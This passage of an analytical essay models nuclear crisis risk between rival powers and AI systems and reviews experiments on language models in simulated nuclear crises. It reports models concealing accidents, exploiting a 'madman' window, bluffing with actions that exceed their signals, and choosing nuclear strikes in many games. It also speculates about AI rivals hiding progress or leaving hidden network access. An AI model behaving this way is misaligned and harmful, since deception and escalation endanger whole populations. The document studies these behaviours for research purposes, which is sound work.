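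Faster thinking helps less if part of the checking is waiting. Suppose one of the two minutes is spent thinking and the other waiting for satellite or radar data. Thinking ten times faster then cuts the checking time only to 66 seconds, and the chance that an alarm is unresolved after 10 minutes falls to 0.011 percent, which is still about 60 times lower than at human speed.

A slow operation also leaves time to catch the AI's own mistakes. In 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to CNN's account in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

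Cyberattacks are closer to the last row of the first table. An AI system whose weapons depend on a network might have only seconds before an intruder disables them. Suppose the attack leaves one minute to check an alarm instead of ten. If checking consists entirely of thinking, a system that thinks ten times faster keeps the risk at 0.67 percent per alarm. If half of the original two minutes was waiting, checking takes 66 seconds on average, and 40 percent of alarms are still unresolved at the deadline. The waiting time, which reduced the benefit of faster thinking against missiles, now makes each alarm about 60 times as dangerous.

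Speed could also raise the number of alarms if AI rivals constantly probe each other's networks and each probe might be the start of an attack. But a system that kept some of its weapons off the network would have no deadline for responding to an alarm, just as a state with hidden submarines has none. For AI rivals, keeping weapons off the network may matter more than checking alarms faster.

### Forged signals

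The formula treats false alarms as accidents, but an attacker can also forge a signal designed to pass the checks it will meet. A European Leadership Network (2026) framework examines AI, deepfakes, cyber operations and three other technologies together, because their combined effect on nuclear command systems could be worse than the effect of each alone. For instance, an attacker might plant false data in one sensor and disable another that would have contradicted it. Faster checking helps little if every source the system consults contains the same false data.

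Someone who fakes an attack can also choose when to do it. Barrett and colleagues include one deliberate cause of false alarms, a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like a strike by the other power. If leaders might launch in calm times, they estimate a median of 0.0006 attack warnings a year from this cause, against 0.01 from ordinary false alarms. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, the terrorist figure falls to 0.0000008, because terrorists would have to strike during a crisis by chance. Barrett and colleagues note that terrorists might instead time their attack for a crisis, which would remove most of that reduction. A third AI system that hoped to gain from a war between two others would also have good reason to wait for a crisis.

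### Faults that similar systems share

Rival AI systems may be trained on similar data, run on the same kinds of chips and rely on the same software, so an input that fools one could fool the other at the same moment.

Suppose that each side has 100 false alarms a year, lasting 2 minutes on average. If the alarms are independent, the two sides will have alarms that overlap about

100 × 100 × (2 + 2) / 525,600 = 0.076 times a year,

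or once in 13 years (525,600 is the number of minutes in a year). Now suppose that just one in a hundred alarms comes from a cause that strikes both sides, such as a solar storm that both misread in the same way. They will then have simultaneous alarms once a year from this cause alone. Checking ten times faster would reduce the independent overlaps to once in about 130 years, but would leave the shared ones at once a year, although each would be shorter.

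Simultaneous false alarms are more dangerous than two separate ones because each side reacts to the other. If one side raises its readiness while it checks its alarm, the other's sensors detect the change, which looks like confirmation of the attack it already suspects. The second side then raises its own readiness, which seems to confirm the first side's alarm. At human speed, this spiral might take an hour, during which someone might call the other side. AI systems could go through several rounds in seconds if their readiness depends on software.

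A fault can also be common to the part of a system that raises the alarm and the part that checks it. If a share s of false alarms can never be resolved for this reason, the formula becomes

s + (1 − s) × exp(−decision time / checking time).

If s is 0.1 percent, the chance that an alarm is unresolved rises only slightly at human speed, from 0.67 to 0.77 percent. When checking is ten times faster, the chance falls only to 0.1 percent, instead of almost to zero.

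There appears to be no published measurement of how often similar AI systems raise the same false alarm, so the figures of one in a hundred and 0.1 percent are only illustrations. Similarity could also help, because a system that discovers a solar storm has fooled it can guess that its rival has made the same mistake, and could send the evidence before the rival acts. The rival might not believe it, since an attacker would have reason to send the same message.

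### When people do the checking

If people keep the final say over some AI systems, the time they have to check each warning depends on how many warnings they must handle. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that images, reports and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them.

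By a standard result about queues, delays grow quickly as warnings become more frequent. Suppose one official takes 2 minutes on average to settle a warning and handles them in order of arrival. If warnings are rare, 0.67 percent are still unresolved after 10 minutes, as before. If they arrive at random every 4 minutes on average, some have to wait for earlier ones, so the average time until a warning is settled doubles to 4 minutes and the share unresolved after 10 minutes rises to 8 percent. With a warning every two and a half minutes on average, that share is 37 percent, and with more than one every 2 minutes, the official never catches up.

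NORAD's display conferences were far less frequent, averaging no more than five a week in the busiest year. But AI can produce material for human review much faster. On the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of an AI-enabled command system, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Agahi cites a strike that day on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence.

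Adding officials would shorten the queue but would not solve the other problem that Slovic and Lin raise, which is that people can misjudge an accurate warning. In their example of a military exercise, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official concludes that the other side is preparing to attack. Because the data behind this false alarm are accurate, checking the sensors again would not reveal the mistake.

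They also describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered using a nuclear weapon to end a hypothetical ground war with Iran. Among those shown an option that would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to fighting on, compared with 27.6 percent among those shown one that would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both options side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent. The respondents were not leaders facing a deadline, but the result suggests that the probability of the last step in the fault tree depends on which options are presented, and that an AI system that drew up the list could change that probability without lying.

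Taking people out of the process would remove the queue, but it would also remove the last chance for someone to doubt the warning. RAND describes Russia's "Dead Hand" as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, and lists a false indication of attack in that system as one route to accidental nuclear use.

### Buying more time

Barrett and colleagues used their model to test two remedies. One is for both countries to keep their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that submarine missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones. This lengthens the decision time without changing the number of alarms or the checking time. If both sides do it credibly, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, and if only one does, it falls to 0.5 percent. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, the median falls proportionally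 more, from 0.3 to 0.03 percent a year.

The submarines' locations would have to be verifiable, and a country that expected no attack from close range would be more vulnerable to one. AI rivals would find a similar agreement harder to keep. A submarine must travel thousands of kilometres to get back in close range, but a system that promised to withdraw from its rival's networks could leave hidden access behind and return instantly.

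The other remedy, suggested by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, is to lower the alert level part of the time, so that an alarm in those periods could not lead to a launch. The median falls from 0.9 to 0.5 percent if both countries do this half the time, and to 0.7 percent if only one does. Neither side announces when its forces are off alert, so an attacker could never be sure of catching them unprepared, and deterrence should hold.

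This remedy does not depend on checking speed, so it would work against hard alarms, forged signals and shared faults as well as ordinary alarms. But it depends entirely on secrecy. Barrett and colleagues warn that one country might learn to detect the other's alert level first, which would give it a reason to strike when that level was low. AI systems that can sift through years of satellite images and radio traffic might be very good at finding patterns that reveal a country's alert level.

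## Miscalculation in crises between capable rivals

A war can also begin without a false alarm, because one side deliberately took a risk and lost. Such a war is harder to explain than one caused by a faulty chip. War destroys part of what the rivals are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on roughly the division that a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents rational rivals from doing so. His answers also indicate which causes of war would remain if both sides reasoned very well.

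### How rivals miss a deal that both prefer

Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. They keep whatever split they agree on, or each pays $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is then worth

0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let w be side A's chance of winning, and let a and b be what war costs sides A and B, as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share is between w − a and w + b. The costs of war create this range, and more destructive weapons widen it. Two AI systems that could destroy each other would have a very wide range of deals to choose from.

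Rivals could still miss a bargain that both prefer to war if they disagree about who would win. If they are dividing $100 and each is sure of victory, each values war at $80 after its costs, and no split satisfies both. Fully rational sides with the same evidence would agree on the odds, so Fearon traces such disagreements to information that only one side has. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Sharing that intelligence might have won Japan concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

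A side can also know the odds and not know how much its rival will tolerate. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that war would cost B $40, so that B would settle for $10, and a 20 percent chance that it would cost B only $10, so that B would hold out for $40. A can safely ask for $60. If A asks for $90 instead, it expects

0.8 × $90 + 0.2 × $30 = $78,

so it asks for $90 and accepts a one-in-five chance of war. A has made no mistake in its reasoning.

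A will accept less risk of war if war would be more destructive, but it will still accept some. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, war would leave A $1,000 worse off, and B may have committed itself to refusing less than $40, like the system in Torges's example that rejects unfair offers. A still does better on average by asking for $90 than for $60 if it thinks the chance of such a commitment is below about 2.8 percent.

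Asking a rival what it would tolerate doesn't help, because the rival has reason to exaggerate. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings; three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believable, a warning has to involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer wouldn't accept. Mobilising troops can do this because it creates a real risk of war, so the most convincing signals are also dangerous.

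Even rivals with no secrets may fail to reach a deal if neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two rivals are dividing $100, fighting costs each of them $20, and whoever attacks first wins 80 percent of the time. Attacking first is then worth $80 − $20 = $60, so no division of the $100 gives both sides enough to hold back. If the attacker wins 60 percent of the time, each side needs only $40 and a deal is possible. The threat of later punishment does not restrain a gunslinger, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves, and thinks they mainly make other disputes harder to settle. The advantage could be larger for AI rivals, whose weapons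 might disable the other side in seconds.

### Risk as a means of pressure

When both sides have a secure second strike, a threat of all-out attack is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicide. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains Schelling's alternative, a threat that leaves something to chance, in which one side takes a step that might lead to disaster without anyone choosing it. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes Schelling's image of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse who disagree about what to do next. Neither would jump, but either can move closer to the edge and wait for the other to give in.

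Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, call this strategy, brinkmanship, "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". Their history of the Cuban crisis shows how bargaining can prolong the danger. By Thursday 25 October 1962 the Soviet leadership was willing to withdraw its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but it also agreed to "look around" for something better. Khrushchev offered those terms on Friday. On Saturday he also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey, apparently encouraged by the American navy's mild enforcement of the blockade and by a newspaper column suggesting a trade. That same day a Soviet missile shot down the U-2, and that night B-59 surfaced among American warships. The American government did not know about the Soviet discussions. If each government had known the other's limits on Thursday,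 they might have settled before Saturday, the most dangerous day of the crisis.

Powell defines a side's resolve as the largest risk of nuclear attack that it would run in order to prevail. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 10 more than backing down, and that disaster would be 1,000 worse. Pressing on is worthwhile as long as the risk r satisfies

(1 − r) × 10 > r × 1,000,

which means a risk of up to about 1 percent. A very capable system could work out this limit more accurately than Kennedy or Khrushchev, and it would be less likely to exceed the limit by mistake. But it would have no reason to set the limit at zero, because a side that accepts no risk has to give way in every dispute.

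Making a disaster less harmful can make it more likely. If a partial defence halved the damage in this example, the acceptable risk would rise to almost 2 percent. Powell similarly concludes that missile defence would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely unless it worked extremely well, because the country would press harder in crises. AI rivals that learned to recover quickly from attacks might also become bolder.

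Over many crises, a small accepted risk adds up to a large cumulative probability of war.

| Risk in each crisis | After 10 crises | After 100 crises | After 1,000 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At Hellman's rate of one major crisis in 50 years, a 1 percent risk that deterrence fails in each crisis amounts to 0.02 percent a year, and 100 crises would take 5,000 years. If a speed factor of 1,000 made crises 1,000 times as frequent, there would be 20 a year, with a yearly risk of 18 percent. Both the frequency and the yearly risk are probably too high for AI rivals, because they would still need something to quarrel about and the less resolute side often gives up before the risk reaches its limit.

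Crises may also become rarer as rivals get to know each other. In Powell's account, brinkmanship happens only when it is unclear which side has more resolve. If both know, the less resolute side gives way at the start and nobody runs any risk. But giving way may invite further demands. If a side expects to eventually lose 100 instead of 10 by backing down, it will accept a 9 percent risk. An upgrade to either system could also make everything its rival had learned about it out of date. And in Powell's earlier model, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable, and the more resolute side can lose.

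Rivals can also put pressure on each other by fighting on a small scale. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, studies the trade-off between using more force and running a greater risk of escalation, and finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger is more likely to coerce a nuclear-armed rival if it has a limited option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. Precise cyberweapons might give AI systems many such options. Each attack could be safer than a conventional one, but there might be more attacks.

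Faster AI systems could raise or lower the chance that a limited war turns nuclear by accident, depending on whether they speed up the end of the fighting, the accidents, or both. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a limited war with one rate at which it ends normally and another at which it accidentally becomes nuclear. The chance that it becomes nuclear is the accident rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With an accident rate of 1 percent a day and a normal ending rate of 10 percent a day, that chance is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If faster systems finish the fighting ten times as quickly and the daily accident rate stays the same, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If only the accident rate rises tenfold, the chance rises to 50 percent. If both rates rise tenfold, it stays at about 9 percent.

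Schram leaves the effect of rapid decisions to future research, but in the model, sides may fight more aggressively to end a war before an accident happens. Schram suggests this is one reason the Soviet Union cracked down so quickly in Hungary in 1956. Between AI systems, a sudden heavy attack meant to end a small conflict could easily look like the start of a large one.

### Fast moves and unclear signals

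Much of what happens in a standoff is less serious than a crisis. For example, two systems might agree to stay out of certain networks, and each might comply because cheating would end the agreement. Game theorists call this a repeated game. If each side immediately sees what the other does, faster moves make cooperation easier, because a cheater benefits only until its rival responds.

But reacting more often can make cooperation break down when the evidence is noisy, as Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). Suppose a system monitors a rival's power use for signs of forbidden work, and cheating raises the day's reading by an average of three standard deviations (a measure of its normal random variation). An alarm set at two standard deviations above normal catches 84 percent of cheating days and gives a false alarm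 on about one honest day in 44.

Now suppose the system judges a hundred short readings a day. Random variation mostly cancels out over a day but not over a few minutes, so cheating raises each short reading by only 0.3 standard deviations. With the same threshold, an honest rival would set off about two false alarms a day. A stricter threshold could bring the rate back to one every 44 days, but it would catch less than 7 percent of cheating days. If every alarm leads to retaliation, the agreement is of little use with either threshold.

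A system monitoring its rival could add up its readings and judge them once a day, but this works well only if the rival can't see the running total. A rival that sees a low total late in the day knows it can cheat safely until midnight. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that delaying the release of information can make cooperation possible because it prevents this kind of cheating.

Speed does less harm when the evidence consists of separate incidents that cheating makes more common, such as intrusions found in a network. Let G be what each side gains per day from cooperation, T the extra it could gain per day by cheating, and L the number of times more often incidents happen when someone cheats. With very frequent moves, the most that patient partners can keep is

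G − T/(L − 1).

With G = 10, T = 6 and L = 4, the rivals keep 8 of the 10. They lose the other 2 because they occasionally punish an honest partner after bad luck. If L is only 1.5, the result is negative and cooperation fails. Reacting still faster changes neither result, because both depend on how clearly an incident points to cheating.

Evidence of good behaviour is much less useful to fast-moving rivals. Suppose an honest rival passes an inspection about once a week and a cheating one rarely does. Even an honest rival will almost certainly not pass one in any given minute, so a system that punished its rival after each minute without a passed inspection would punish it nearly all the time.

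Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved a stronger result for evidence that arrives continuously, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). They studied two firms that want to keep prices high by limiting output, but see only a market price that also moves at random. If they can adjust output quickly enough, the firms cannot sustain any collusion.

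AI rivals would do best to adopt rules whose violations leave clear evidence, and to wait a fixed time before responding when the evidence is ambiguous, much as stock exchanges pause trading. These measures could keep some disputes from growing into crises. They would not prevent a disarming first strike, which leaves the victim unable to retaliate.

### When one side expects to fall behind

A side that expects to be weaker later may attack now, even if it does not fear an attack from its growing rival. In Fearon's model, it fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once the balance has shifted.

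Suppose A and B dispute a prize that yields $10 a year, and each year's income counts for 10 percent less than the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth $100. War costs B $20 and each side is equally likely to win, so fighting now is worth $30 to B. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent. Fighting would then be worth less than nothing to B, so A could take the whole prize without resistance. The most A can offer B for staying peaceful is this year's $10. Both would prefer a permanent even split to war, but A can't credibly promise to honour the split after it becomes stronger, so B attacks now.

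In this example, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise from 50 percent to more than about 58 percent within a year. If the change takes only a tenth of a year, A can hand over only about $1 of income before it is complete, and a rise of one percentage point is enough to make B attack. Rapid change is dangerous in this model because it leaves little time to compensate the side falling behind.

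In this example, war costs less than the prize is worth. If war would cost B $60, fighting now would be worth −$10 to B, and B would prefer peace on any terms. A secure second strike is meant to have this effect. The danger returns if B expects A's next improvement to take away B's second strike and leave B facing destruction.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes this argument about states racing to build superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it were the only one to have superintelligence. Treaties signed beforehand would not reassure the other countries, because nobody could enforce them afterwards. The same reasoning applies to rival AI systems, such as Agent-4 and Deep-2 in the AI Futures Project's story.

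Most declining powers faced a single decision, over many years, about whether to strike a rising rival first, but AI systems might face one before each of a rival's major upgrades. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI capabilities to grow in jumps, and perhaps exponentially if systems improve themselves. Goldstein writes about war between AI systems and people, but jumps would cause the same problem between two AI systems. If upgrades came monthly and each carried a 1 percent chance that the rival would strike first, the risk over a year would be about 11 percent.

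If two systems improved at the same pace, the balance between them would not change, and the risk would come mainly from uncertainty about who was ahead. Faster thinking would also not speed up improvements that need new chips or long experiments. And a rising side can make itself less threatening by giving up some sources of its strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of compensating rivals for territorial gains, and an AI system could similarly transfer chips to its rival before an upgrade. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would help only if each side could verify the other's compliance.

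### Whether AI rivals could bargain better

Much of what made human crises dangerous might not apply to AI systems. They could calculate the cumulative risk of repeated brinkmanship and look for a settlement before the first crisis. They could exchange thousands of proposals in the time a diplomatic letter took in 1962. They might also be able to show each other how they make decisions, which Kennedy and Khrushchev could not do. If A could test a copy of B's code, it could find out whether B would really refuse $10, and B would gain nothing by bluffing.

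Code that a rival can read could also solve the gunslingers' problem. Each system could run a program that holds fire if it verifies that the other's program will do the same. A system about to become stronger could prove that its successor will keep the present deal. Neither system would need to reveal everything, since a jointly built inspector could examine both in a sealed computer and report only whether a promise will be kept. If this worked, it would remove both the secrets and the broken promises that cause war in Fearon's model.

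*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which introduces a Center on Long-Term Risk series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, argues that AI systems fail to avoid conflict only if at least one of two conditions holds. One is that conflict isn't bad by the systems' own standards, so no available outcome is better for all of them than conflict. Fearon's range makes this unlikely for two rivals that both expect to suffer from a war. It could still happen if they wanted things they could not share, or did not mind being destroyed.

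The other condition is that systems able to fight a destructive war are not yet able to avoid one. This condition is the more serious worry, because destroying a rival's data centre is probably much easier than proving how a complex AI system will behave. Goldstein lists the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities and interpreting AI systems among the likely causes of war between AIs and people. AI rivals might understand each other better, but they would still have to check that the code they were shown was the code controlling the weapons, and that no hidden copy would act differently. A thorough search for hidden copies might also expose the weapons a side relies on for its second strike.

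Even a rival's general progress is hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines this problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposed arrangement based on threats of sabotage. States can count a rival's chips and data centres, but better algorithms are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. States could also overestimate a rival's progress, for example by interpreting a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service as a race to superintelligence. A rival may have reason to hide its progress to avoid sabotage, or to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

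More openness would reduce these mistakes, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that it could backfire if a country learned that its rival was further ahead than it had feared. Fearon's model also implies this, because shared information removes disagreements about strength but not the reason to attack before a shift in power that both sides correctly foresee. Only a commitment that outlasts the shift would remove that reason.

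Binding commitments can also cause conflict if the rivals make them separately. A system that irrevocably commits to taking at least $60 of the $100 can force its rival to accept $40, so each has reason to commit first. If both make this commitment before seeing the other's, no deal is possible. The systems could also acquire clashing ideas of fairness from training, which Torges compares to upbringing in different human cultures. In experiments where one person offers another a share of a sum and both get nothing if the offer is refused, average offers from Western students were usually between 42 and 48 percent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

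Tools that would help AI rivals bargain better are plausible, but the rivals would need them before their first serious crisis. The most dangerous period may therefore be when they can already destroy each other but cannot yet verify each other's promises. Torges argues that developers are better placed to solve the problem early. They don't yet know which rules for dividing things would favour their own system, so they have less to argue about, and they could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways or build a single system together.

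## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers study how AI systems handle crises by having language models play or advise the leaders of rival powers in games. This work began in 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time run eight invented nations to see whether it would escalate a conflict, as a Stanford HAI policy brief describes. Experiments published in 2026 measured how often newer models threaten or use nuclear weapons in these games.

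### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the longest of these games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

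In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne scored each action on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions of the actions. The side with the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game immediately.

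Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model chose a nuclear alert or anything stronger, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing the action with one that was one to three steps more forceful. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and affected 46 actions, or about 7 percent. Because Payne chose the accident rate, those numbers don't measure how accident-prone AI systems would be, but the models' responses to the accidents are informative.

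The program prompted models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none did. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that it had gained a "'madman' window", because the rival might now think it unpredictable. Rivals treated accidents as deliberate. When Claude escalated by accident, for example, GPT-5.2 attributed the move to a "consistent escalation bias".

Keeping quiet about an accident was not clearly a mistake, since a side that had attacked on purpose could also claim an accident. A rival's accident was also hard to tell from ordinary deception, because the models' actions went well beyond their signals in 10 to 24 percent of turns, often deliberately. Rivals that bluff often may therefore find it harder to survive their own accidents.

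### What the 95 percent figure counts

In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical use, meaning a strike with battlefield nuclear weapons, also in 95 percent. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that such weapons were used in almost all games. News coverage centred on the 95 percent figure but differed on what it measured. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signals, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to use.

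The count of games with tactical use may be somewhat too high. It includes every game that reached that level or higher, and two of the higher levels are only threats to attack cities. According to the paper's appendix, such threats appear to have come before any nuclear use three times. If nobody used a nuclear weapon later in those games, the true count would be 17 of 21, or 81 percent.

The rates fall sharply for more destructive actions. Each model's column covers its own 14 games, and the last column covers all 21.

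| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic threat or above | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic attack | 0% | 7% | 14% | at most 14% |

Strategic attack, meaning strikes on the rival's capital and cities, comes closest to deterrence failure. It happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and strikes on military targets in another, but accidents turned both into strategic attacks.

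Claude probably avoided a strategic attack partly by luck, since an accident could have escalated its action beyond the level it chose. In nine games it reached a strategic threat or higher, and a strategic threat is two steps below a strategic attack. If accidental escalations of one, two and three steps were equally likely, each turn at that level carried a 3 to 10 percent risk of a strategic attack. Over nine such turns, the chance of at least one would be between 26 and 61 percent.

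### Deadlines and threats

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in only one of its six open-ended games but in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against another model and won six of the eight with deadlines. All three strategic attacks came in games with deadlines.

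On Payne's scale, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200 under a deadline, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed (from 187 to 198 and from 183 to 180, respectively). Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Another included the statement that "all options must be considered". This wording, rather than the deadline, may have caused some of GPT-5.2's change.

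A standoff between AI systems would have no scheduled last turn, so the open-ended games are the better comparison for most of the standoff. But a system would effectively face a deadline if it expected its rival's next upgrade to leave it unable to retaliate after a first strike.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made a rival back down. Rivals de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, and after 14 or 18 percent of those at the level of tactical use or above (the paper gives both figures). The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions in the 21 games. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne calls the models "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold.

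The forecasts give a rough measure of miscalculation. In 6 percent of Claude's forecasts, 8 percent of Gemini's and 11 percent of GPT-5.2's, the rival's action scored at least 200 points higher than predicted. A 200-point gap is larger than the one between all-out conventional war and a nuclear test meant as a warning.

### Single decisions

A benchmark can separately test influences that are mixed together in a game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the threat. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

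In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM). Almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

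Across all models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies. Sentences that called the threat existential and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

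The language used in the simulation can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a contest over a resource, against a rival without nuclear weapons. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When it was already winning easily, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese.

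The language the model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. In a follow-up test, Touchent told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude launched 93 percent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, although the instruction had nothing to do with the decision. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

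GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advising a real state on one decision | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leading a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leading a nuclear power for up to 20 turns | 100% of games |
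| Touchent, in English | Last move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 100% of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Payne's figures may include some threats and a game contains many decisions. Even so, the differences are so large that it is hard to give a single rate at which GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons.

### Why inconsistent answers matter

The models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark often changed their answers when asked the same question again. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and this share ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of these prompts, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others.

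An average launch rate doesn't show this inconsistency. Suppose two systems each launch in 1 percent of tests. One always launches in a particular situation and never in 99 others. The other has a 1 percent chance of launching in any situation. If both face one of those 99 situations 1,000 times, the first never launches, but the second almost certainly does at least once.

The models in the benchmark often made different decisions when given the same prompt again. Seventy-eight percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts on which it chose a non-nuclear option in another run. This weakens the earlier argument that a fast system adds little risk when it reconsiders an attack without new information, because that argument assumes the system keeps reaching the same decision.

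Random errors are the easiest to remove. Requiring five runs to all agree before a launch would catch nearly all of them, though it would miss a mistake that every run makes. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

Testing can't easily rule out rare launches either. Claude answered about 29,600 escalation questions without choosing nuclear use. The 3/n formula, used earlier for the years without a nuclear war, gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate at which it would choose nuclear use. The real bound is higher, because the formula assumes independent answers and these were all variations on 76 scenarios. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a system that made 10,000 such decisions would launch once on average.

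### Why these are not failure rates

The risk of war implied by Payne's results depends on which outcomes and games are counted, so the results are not a reliable estimate of the chance that a crisis between AI systems ends in war. If the three strategic attacks came in separate games, they occurred in 14 percent of games. With one major crisis every 50 years, as Hellman estimated, that gives an annual risk of 0.3 percent, which matches the middle of the range from the nuclear record only by coincidence. Counting only the deliberate attack gives 0.1 percent a year, counting tactical use gives 1.9 percent, and counting only open-ended games gives zero.

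None of the experiments measures how often crises happen, because every scenario starts in or near one. In one of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, an enemy has already destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. A system that handles such a situation badly might still be very good at avoiding it.

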